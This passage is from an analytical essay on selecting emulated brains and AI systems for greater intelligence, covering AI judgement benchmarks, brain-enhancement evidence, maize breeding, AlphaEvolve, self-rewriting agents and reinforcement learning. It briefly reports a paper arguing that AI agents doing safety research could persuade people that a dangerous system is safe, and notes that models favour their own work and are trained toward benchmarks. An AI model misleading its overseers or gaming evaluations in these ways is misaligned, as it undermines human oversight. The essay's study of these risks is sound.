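*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured how well AI models can do this for proposals in AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion would agree with the choice an estimated 77 per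 cent of the time.

Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the human choice on 60 per cent of the pairs, the highest rate of any model. The others ranged down to about 41 per cent, and with only 92 pairs none of them could be distinguished from chance. Fable 5 was also the only model that consistently did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48 per cent at low effort to 60 per cent at maximum.

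On the bell-curve assumption, if a judge picks the better of two random candidates with probability *p*, the correlation between its judgments and true quality is *r* = sin(π(*p* − ½)). For *p* = 0.60, *r* is about 0.31. If such a judge chose among the thousand altered mathematicians, the winner would be roughly 5 points worse than the original. The 0.60 figure probably overstates the models' ability, because the test left out the close calls. However, it measures agreement with human researchers, who may be wrong.

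Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the question that had prompted the proposals, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. A selection programme that used these models as examiners would select for researchers who stick closely to the question, whether or not that improves their ideas.

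Human judges had trouble too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion raised this to 68 per cent, but only for judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some of the disagreements were trivial, and 17 per cent arose because somebody had misread the proposal. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about what would work, and 21 per cent from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading won't settle those differences, and it isn't clear that there is a single true ranking for a test to find.

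Critics in an online discussion of *TASTE* thought the comparison unfair to the models because the humans could talk to one another and the models couldn't. One reader calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the models had little text to reason in and couldn't search the web. A member of the team agreed that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. He also thought later models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

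An experimenter could use a measurable sign of success instead of human opinion. *TastyBench* (2025) used the rate at which other researchers cited a paper, and found that the leading models of the time predicted it poorly. But citations depend on fashion and presentation as well as quality, so variants selected for predicting them might mainly learn what is fashionable.

The larger danger is that nobody notices the mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive anyone. Where researchers have to rely on their own flawed judgement, errors that look right to them will survive. A programme that selected minds for wisdom would likewise keep any variant whose bad advice sounded wise to the people marking it.

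### Test scores and real work

Even tests with clear answers may be poor measures of how well a mind does a job. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October scored 65 per cent on average. They suggest that models do better on benchmarks than at work partly because benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, and because developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks.

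*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the office tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, so the index was no help in choosing between them. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by humans, a serious fault if a model has to judge whether a variant has improved on its template.

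These results come from one small organisation, and its tasks are not a general measure of intelligence. The results still suggest that a selection programme would need to test variants on long, realistic work, and that skilled people would need a lot of time to mark it.

Snapshots would make one useful kind of test possible. In 2040, an experimenter could start copies of a scientist from a snapshot made in 2030, show them the rival lines of research that were open in 2030, and ask which would succeed. The experimenter would know many of the answers, but the copies couldn't have heard them, and they would gain nothing by flattering her. To tell a variant that is right 62 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent of the time, she would have to ask each of them about 5,000 questions.

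## Whether a human brain could be altered for the better

Shulman's argument depends on at least a few alterations improving an emulated brain, because even a perfect test can't help if every altered copy is worse than the original. The available evidence is indirect and comes from evolution, surgery, drugs, genetics and experiments on mice.

### Surviving damage and gaining ability

Far more changes to a brain would harm it than improve it. Suppose someone changed the strengths of a million randomly chosen connections in an emulated mathematician's brain. The old strengths came from how she grew and what she learned, and the new ones would reflect neither. If she was lucky she wouldn't notice, but she might lose a skill or have a seizure. Hanson expects little from random changes for this reason, and he also thinks people will understand brains too poorly to redesign them.

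Some of Hanson's readers answer that brains can tolerate major changes. Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting half the brain. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, though usually with a weak hand and half their field of vision missing. If a brain can survive that, it should also survive the small changes an experimenter would make while looking for improvements.

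But the brain's ability to survive damage doesn't show that improvements are easy to reach. An airliner can land on one engine, but random changes to that engine would be very unlikely to make the plane fly faster. The children also need months or years of relearning, and they regain only ordinary ability.

Resilience may not make the search easier, because a brain that weakens the effects of harmful changes may also weaken the effects of helpful ones. In the earlier example of a thousand altered mathematicians, the alterations lowered scores by 10 points on average, with a spread of 5, and the best variant gained about 6. If resilience made every effect a tenth as large, the best variant would gain only 0.6 points, and the experimenter would need just as many variants to find any gain at all. Resilience helps her only if it weakens harmful effects more than helpful ones, which is possible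 because a brain that can learn might work around a bad change and make use of a good one.

### Why evolution hasn't already made the change

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes asking of any supposed enhancement why people haven't already evolved that way if it would be an improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They accept that evolution can miss improvements, but argue that an enhancement is more likely to work if someone can explain why evolution missed it. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) sorts the acceptable explanations into three kinds.

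One reason a human brain might be improved is that circumstances have changed since it evolved. Constant alertness to movement helped people who lived among predators, but it distracts someone reading a spreadsheet. An emulation's circumstances would have changed much more than ours have. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a better capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or finding one's way by landmarks. An emulated mathematician could probably do without both of those abilities.

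A second explanation is that evolution couldn't make the change, or hasn't had time. The human appendix may be an example of evolution getting stuck. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it in one operation, but evolution can't easily shrink it step by step because a smaller appendix is more prone to infection.

Even a useful gene spreads slowly. Suppose that one copy of a gene in 10,000 is a new version that raises reproductive success by 0.1 per cent. The ratio of new versions to old then grows by about 0.1 per cent per generation, and to reach half the population it has to rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1. That takes

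ln(9,999) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 9,200 generations

or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. An experimenter who found an improvement in one emulation could give it to every copy in the next round, though a test would struggle to detect an advantage as small as 0.1 per cent.

The third explanation is that evolution favours reproduction, while people want other things. Many people consider contraception an improvement, but evolution would not favour it because it reduces reproduction. The same may sometimes be true of greater intelligence. *How Does Cognition Determine an Individual's Fitness?*, a 2025 review of research on animals, notes that brain tissue uses a lot of energy and that one mental ability can conflict with another, so cleverer animals may have either more or fewer surviving offspring. Where greater intelligence lowers fitness, its absence is only weak evidence that it was impossible.

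Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, put forward a narrower version of the challenge: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Algernon Argument* uses the law to judge drugs and supplements. A claimed enhancer is more believable if its effect is small, if it is too complicated for evolution to have produced, or if it has a biological drawback that its user doesn't mind. The stimulant modafinil may pass because it seems to make people burn more energy, which matters less when food is cheap. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about such drugs, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

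Critics of Branwen's argument point out that genes interact. A mutation may help only when two others are present and do harm without them, so evolution could easily have missed it. Branwen replies that this gives no reason to expect a simple change to succeed. I think both points are right, and together they count against altering one thing at a time. Evolution has already tried a vast number of single small changes to the brain, so an experimenter who repeats them should expect to find few improvements that evolution missed.

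She can look for combinations of changes instead. Yudkowsky suggests combining changes that each do harm alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would take aeons to assemble. But a list of 1,000 possible alterations contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so she would need some theory for choosing which to try. She can also make changes that evolution never could, because a living brain has to fit inside a skull and get its energy from food.

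### Limits that software would remove

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Fox, 2011) reports that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but burns 20 per cent of the calories a person uses at rest. In the cortex, about 80 per cent of the energy is used for communication. For most of history a hungry family could not have fed a much larger brain, and a baby with a much larger head might not have survived birth.

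Signals also travel slowly along nerve fibres. A thicker fibre carries signals faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40 per cent. As a result, a bigger brain has longer delays between its parts. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as to cross a honeybee's.

Packing cells more tightly would shorten the distances between them, and primate brains already do this unusually well. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, whereas in rodents it rises by only about 60 per cent. Fox reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

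Human neurons may be close to the smallest workable size. They send signals by opening and closing ion channels, which are valves in the cell membrane that sometimes open by accident. A thick fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in a fibre 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one such opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

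Wiring also takes up a larger share of a larger brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the Human Brain*, compared the brains of monkeys, apes and humans. The volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, grows roughly in proportion to brain size, while the volume of white matter, which consists of long-distance fibres, grows as brain size to the power of 1.24. Doubling a brain's size therefore multiplies its white matter by about 2.4. White matter makes up about 35 per cent of a human brain, and Hofman's model predicts about half for a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

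Hofman calculates that processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain. Beyond that, extra tissue would make the brain less efficient. If he's right, the parts of a human brain can't get much smaller, but a bigger brain could still be better. The need for more food and the difficulty of childbirth may have kept human brains from growing larger.

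The operator of an emulation could add simulated neurons without pushing the others apart, speed up signals in selected fibres and stop the ion channels from misfiring. These changes easily meet Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge to explain why evolution hasn't already made a proposed improvement, because evolution had no way to make them.

### An architecture built around the old limits

An emulated brain would start with a design shaped by biological constraints, even if the computer running it removed them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that large brains divide into specialised areas mainly because connecting everything to everything else would take too many resources. An emulation of such a brain would have the same areas and the same few long connections between them, even on a computer that could easily add more. Its neurons would also be adapted to the brain's signal delays,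 so circuits that depend on one signal arriving before another might stop working if every signal arrived at once.

The misfiring channels may also be useful. A brain that has always been noisy might rely on the noise to break out of repetitive patterns of thought, in which case an emulation without it would think less flexibly. This is speculation, but an experimenter would have to check it before correcting the misfiring.

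Long connections between brain areas may be the most promising target. Fox reports that Martijn van den Heuvel found in 2009 that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate steps tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's team, using a different method on 29 healthy people, found that those with the most direct and rapid communication had the best working memory. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from a small sample, but they suggest that a shortage of long connections limits thinking.

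In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes adding artificial connections to the brains of living people. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes tend to kill neurons where they go in. Adding a million connections to an emulation would mean adding a million entries to a file, but the emulation might not be able to learn to use the new connections.

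Some evidence also suggests that neural circuits have little room for improvement. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth notes that the brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different but have much the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. When separate lineages evolve the same arrangement, it is probably a good one. But all these animals have brains made of cells that are slow and use a lot of energy, so the similarity shows what works best with such cells and is much weaker evidence of what would work without their limits.

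### Smarter mice and bigger brains

The best evidence that a simple change can improve a working brain comes from mice. Tang, Tsien and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic Enhancement of Learning and Memory in Mice*, altered a receptor that helps the brain form memories. The receptor opens when two connected neurons are active at about the same time, which starts a process that strengthens the connection. One of its components, NR2B, keeps it open longer. Adults have less NR2B than young animals, so the researchers bred mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene that were active in the forebrain.

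The altered mice recognised a familiar object better than normal mice did one day and three days after seeing it, but not after a week. They learned faster where a platform was hidden in a pool of water. They also formed stronger memories of places and sounds paired with an electric shock, and lost their fear faster once the shocks stopped.

Han, Nedergaard, Goldman and colleagues (2013), in *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells*, changed the brain's supporting cells instead. They injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, which help regulate the connections between neurons. As the mice grew up, the human cells spread through their forebrains, where they remained larger than mouse glia and carried chemical signals about three times as fast. These mice learned mazes and fear associations faster than untreated mice, while mice that received glia from other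 mice showed no such gain.

So one gene or one type of cell can improve several kinds of learning in a brain that nobody fully understands, which supports Shulman's argument. However, the tests were simple, and a mouse that remembers a toy for three days isn't necessarily any better at solving new problems. The glia experiment also used cells from a more intelligent species, and humans have no such species to draw on.

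Brain size is the other obvious thing to change. *Messing with the mind* (2014) notes that the space inside our ancestors' skulls tripled over about three million years, from 450 to 1,350 millilitres, although their bodies grew too. Among people alive today, brain size and intelligence are only loosely related. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation at 0.33 in 2008 and at about 0.4 in their 2021 update. The largest meta-analysis, *Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations* (Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022), combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and concluded that most reasonable methods give a lower figure, in the mid-0.20s.

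If brain size and IQ scores have a correlation of 0.25, differences in brain size account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10 per cent, would on average score about 4 points higher (0.25 × 15). There is little reason to expect this trend to continue up to a doubled brain, where it would add nearly 40 points. Nobody has a brain of that size, and the correlation partly reflects genes and upbringing that affect both brain size and test scores. The extra neurons in a naturally large brain also developed with the rest of it and were shaped by the same education, unlike neurons that an experimenter adds to an adult emulation.

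### Drugs, single genes and the price of improvement

People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, yet small chemical changes can alter how they learn and feel. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, make it harder to form new memories. A single amino acid difference in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style.

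This sensitivity could help an experimenter. A chemical rule applies to billions of connections at once, so changing one number in an emulation could affect the whole mind and give her real differences to select from. But she may also change the person. If an alteration gives a mathematician a perfect memory but makes her lose interest in mathematics, she is no use to her employer. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulations are especially likely to end up with distorted values, partly because the deeper brain structures most involved in values are more varied than the cortex and harder to model.

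Known improvements often have harmful side effects. *Genetic Enhancement of Inflammatory Pain by Forebrain NR2B Overexpression*, a later study listed in the bibliography of Branwen's essay, found that mice with extra NR2B were more sensitive to lasting pain. The bibliography also lists a study of a family in which a mutation in the gene RIMS1 is associated with both enhanced cognition and a disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. An emulation might avoid both problems, because its simulated body need never be inflamed and a camera could send signals to its visual system without using the retina.

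Mental trade-offs are harder to avoid. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (2014) cites evidence of trade-offs between long-term and working memory, and between keeping memories stable and being able to update them. *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children* (2014) describes experiments in which electrical stimulation improved performance on one task but worsened it on another, though it cautions that results from these laboratory tasks may not reflect ordinary life. *Genomic trade-offs* (2018) considers a larger drawback, that some of the genetic changes behind human intelligence also cause autism and schizophrenia. Computing power won't remove the conflict between stability and flexibility, because any system that learns must balance keeping what it has learned against overwriting it.

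Copying could make trade-offs between mental abilities easier to accept. Yudkowsky proposed creating "Specialists", people with one greatly enhanced ability and several weakened ones, and argued that they would widen the range of problems humanity could solve even if each was worse off in other ways. A living person would have to accept those losses permanently, but the owner of an emulation could keep the original and make one variant that holds more in mind at once, another that never forgets and a third that drops a mistaken idea quickly.

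## What repeated selection has achieved in breeding and in AI

People have selected maize for more than a century, and AI researchers now do something similar with programs, AI agents and the weights of language models (the numbers adjusted during training). Nobody has yet run a selection programme on an emulated brain, but these cases bear on whether many rounds of selection can go beyond the range that existed at the start or can only find the best of what was already there.

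### A hundred generations of maize

In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding four lines of maize from one population, saving seed each year from the plants with the most protein, the least protein, the most oil or the least oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after 100 generations. The original kernels contained 8 to 12 per cent protein and 4 to 6 per cent oil. Protein reached 32 per cent in the high-protein line and 4 per cent in the low-protein line, while oil reached 20 per cent in the high-oil line and 1 per cent in the low-oil line.

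Their gains also stayed nearly constant for a century, unlike the gains Chalmers worried about, which halve with every round. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reports that the high-protein line rose from 10.9 to 14.83 per cent in about seventeen years, or 0.23 points a year. It then averaged another 0.21 points a year, reaching 32 per cent by the hundredth generation.

The explanation is that many genes affect the trait. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Suppose 50 genes each come in a high-oil and a low-oil version, and the two are equally common. The chance that a single set of genes contains all 50 high-oil versions is (½)⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. No plant in the first field would have had them all,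 but breeding can bring them together over many generations.

Copies of an emulation don't mix their parts in this way, so a closer parallel is an experiment on flour beetles. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that the beetles' pupae became steadily heavier over 130 generations of selection, and that new mutations best explain why the variation lasted. New alterations can therefore sustain a selection programme, at least for a trait as simple as weight.

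The low maize lines did stop improving. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the difficulty of measuring very small amounts of oil and to physiology, since a seed needs some protein to survive. When the researchers reversed selection after 48 generations, the low lines responded quickly, so they had not run out of genetic variation. Selection may therefore plateau at a physical limit, or at the limit of what the test can measure, while plenty of variation remains.

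High protein in maize was also an easier target for selection than superhuman intelligence would be. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* notes that teosinte, the wild ancestor of maize, has about 30 per cent protein. A century of selection therefore returned the high-protein line to roughly the protein level its ancestors had before domestication. Selection for intelligence beyond the best human would aim for something that, as far as anyone knows, none of our ancestors had.

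Selecting for the amount of protein also made the protein less nourishing. Most of the extra protein consists of zeins, which lack lysine, a nutrient that people and farm animals have to get from food. As a result, lysine makes up a smaller share of the protein in the high-protein line than in ordinary maize.

Selection has worse side effects in animals. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* describes the response of broiler chickens to selection since the 1950s as enormous. But fast-growing broilers are prone to lameness and heart failure, because their legs and hearts have not kept up with their muscles. Dogs bred for flat faces struggle to breathe. An emulation's simulated body could probably avoid such problems, but a mind bred for mathematics might still lose patience or emotional stability if the tests measured only mathematics.

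### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers draws some support from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that an observation selection effect weakens his argument. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life, the intelligent beings there will still find that evolution produced them.

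How far the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

On the "self-sampling assumption", she should reason as if she were a random member of everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. If she also accepts the "self-indication assumption", her existence is evidence that many people exist, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number. The two factors then cancel out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

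Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more people like us if it did. But the assumption has strange consequences, for example that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence tells us almost nothing about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

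Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that observers would not be guaranteed to find. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants. None of this had to happen for people to exist, so it suggests that these abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve. It doesn't show that the last step to human intelligence was easy, because only one lineage is known to have taken it. It also provides no evidence about steps beyond the human level, which no lineage has taken.

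Even if intelligence evolves easily, repeating the process on computers would take an enormous amount of computing power. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, then insects and other animals together have about 10²⁵ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so even the low figure would require about 10¹⁶ chips.

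An engineer could avoid much of this work. A large share of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and it often favoured animals that needed less food over more intelligent ones. Shulman and Bostrom think that selecting directly for intelligence could greatly reduce the work, but they can't tell whether by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

A selection programme that starts from a complete human mind would need far less computation than replaying evolution. Suppose it runs a hundred rounds and tests a thousand variants for a year each in every round. That is 100,000 years of mental life, or 10¹⁶ neuron-years at 10¹¹ neurons per brain. Replaying evolution would take 10³⁴ neuron-years, a billion billion times as many. Even if each neuron in the emulations took ten million times as much computation to model, replaying evolution would still need about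 a hundred billion times as much computation as the programme. But experimenters can't learn from evolution whether a hundred rounds would be enough, or whether the human brain can be improved through a series of small steps at all.

### Evolving programs

In AI, researchers often select programs written by a mind rather than the mind itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score programs. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and prompts a language model to improve it, also showing the model some earlier successes. It then runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database. Each new program inherits its parent's code except for the edited lines, while the language model stays the same throughout.

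*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up study, compares this loop to natural selection. One difference is that natural mutations are random, while a language model trained on a great deal of code mostly suggests changes that a programmer might try. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only thousands of suggestions, where its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method that could also be applied recursively to larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49. The program that discovered the new method had gone through 15 mutations. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some gains were very small, such as lowering one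 bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

So selection among programs can produce results better than the starting program and better than what human experts had found. Inheritance helped. A control version that always gave the language model the original program to improve did clearly worse with the same amount of computation. The language model itself benefited only indirectly, when AlphaEvolve made one of the programs used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

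Later work casts some doubt on how much the evolutionary process contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar system, with much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Asking a language model for many independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Generating programs in sequence, with each attempt conditioned on earlier ones, matched or beat it on six. On these problems, much of the success seems to come from the language model's knowledge.

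These searches can stall, but they can also recover. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes AEvo, in which a separate agent watches the search and changes its procedure when progress stalls. On a task of speeding up a small program, scores rose again after several plateaus, and the best result of the first hundred rounds came from a late jump. People can also adjust the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), mathematicians using AlphaEvolve spent months working out how to state their problems and score the answers so that the search would produce useful results.

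Other groups have reproduced much of AlphaEvolve's performance with public tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied selection to AI agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The system starts with one simple agent and has it improve that code. Each edited agent takes a coding test and joins an archive of earlier agents if it can still edit code. The system then chooses agents from the archive to modify next. New agents inherit their parent's tools and working methods. They all use the same language models, whose weights never change.

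The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well but have few working offspring. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its test problems and has *n* offspring that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the problems and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice that of an agent with no offspring that solves only a fifth of the problems. The weaker agent keeps a small chance of being selected because part of its code may prove useful later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only the current leader would not have produced it.

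After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 problems and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The experiment included three controls, each with one feature changed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
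|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Using the improved agents to make the next improvements added 11 points on SWE-bench. This is some evidence that selected minds could speed up their own selection, though most of the gain came without this step. Keeping an archive of old versions mattered more. Without it, one bad change could damage every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. An experimenter with emulations would therefore have good reason to keep snapshots of variants that didn't win.

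The changes were fairly ordinary. The agents gained a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and picked the best. Such tools can improve an agent's results without making the underlying model more intelligent. They also helped other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench. But on Polyglot, the tools evolved for one model raised the scores of two others by little more than a point. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what the system can do.

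Several successors change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by their whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a problem.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious successor. In the original system, people had written the procedure that suggests improvements, and the agents couldn't change it. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. This matters outside programming, where an agent can get better at a task, such as writing poems, without getting better at improving its own code.

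After 100 rounds, the best hyperagents scored 0.71 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, compared with 0.63 for an existing agent that people had designed. The first agent had scored 0, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. At designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the hyperagents improved from 0.06 to 0.372. A version of the older system that people had adapted by hand to these tasks scored 0.59 and 0.348. The hyperagents' lead over it wasn't statistically significant on either task, but they got their scores without the human adaptation.

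The improved procedures also carried over to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure typically produced no improvement there in 50 rounds, while procedures evolved on the other tasks produced large improvements. An intelligence explosion would need this kind of gain, but the experiments were short and the language models again stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown unbounded or accelerating improvement.

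Evolving the surrounding code may add less when the starting agent is stronger. *AgentEvolver* (2026) reports that, on a harder coding test, an agent solved 600 of 731 tasks (82 per cent) with evolution and 578 (79 per cent) without it. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

### Changing the weights

The closest parallel to altering an emulated brain is to change the weights of a neural network, since the weights do roughly the job that the strengths of connections do in a brain. A family of methods called evolution strategies does this almost blindly. The experimenter makes *n* copies of a model, adds a different set of small random changes to each copy's weights, and tests them all. If *θ* stands for the template's weights, *ε*ᵢ for the changes made to copy *i*, and *R*ᵢ for how far that copy scored above or below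 average, the new template is

*θ* + (*a* / *n*) × (*R*₁*ε*₁ + *R*₂*ε*₂ + … + *R*ₙ*ε*ₙ)

where *a* sets the size of the step. If copies in which a certain weight went up tended to do better, that weight goes up in the template. The next round starts from the new template, and the experimenter can delete all the copies, including the winner.

Most researchers believed that evolution strategies couldn't work on large models, because too many weights would have to change at once. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) successfully used the method to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights. They present it as an alternative to the usual ways of fine-tuning a trained model.

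The result weakens Hanson's argument that random changes to a brain would achieve little because nearly all of them do harm. Evolution strategies don't need any single copy to be much better than the template. Each copy gives a little information about which direction of change is better, and averaging over many copies makes that information usable. Keeping only the best of a thousand variants discards most of the information from the other 999. Small changes work best, since their effects roughly add up. No one knows whether the same would be true of a brain, and testing each altered emulation would take vastly more resources than testing a language model.

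Model merging addresses another of Hanson's objections, that nobody may be able to combine what two copies have learned. It blends the weights of several trained models, and in the evolutionary version an algorithm breeds better recipes for the blend. In 2024, Sakana AI merged a model that was good at Japanese with others that were good at mathematics, and the merged model solved mathematical problems in Japanese better than any of its parents. The parents had all started as copies of one base model and then received different training, much like copies of an emulated lawyer who specialise in patents and divorce. Merging is a form of breeding because the merged model can combine skills that were separate in its parents. The result shows that merging is possible for some artificial networks, though brains may store what they learn in ways that are harder to blend.

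### Reinforcement learning as selection among attempts

Companies that build language models rely much more on reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks the answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. This is a kind of selection among the model's own attempts, and later versions of the model retain the tendencies that produced correct answers.

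*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. It compares models before and after such training by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

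Whether a trained model outperforms its base model can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on one problem to 90 per cent but lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems on average and the base model 5 per cent. With a hundred attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

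Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models weren't just guessing, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one test, they found that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 out of 25.

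"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that the reinforcement learning it studied drew out reasoning the base model could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve. But distillation needs a better teacher, so it can't produce the first mind that is better than all the others.

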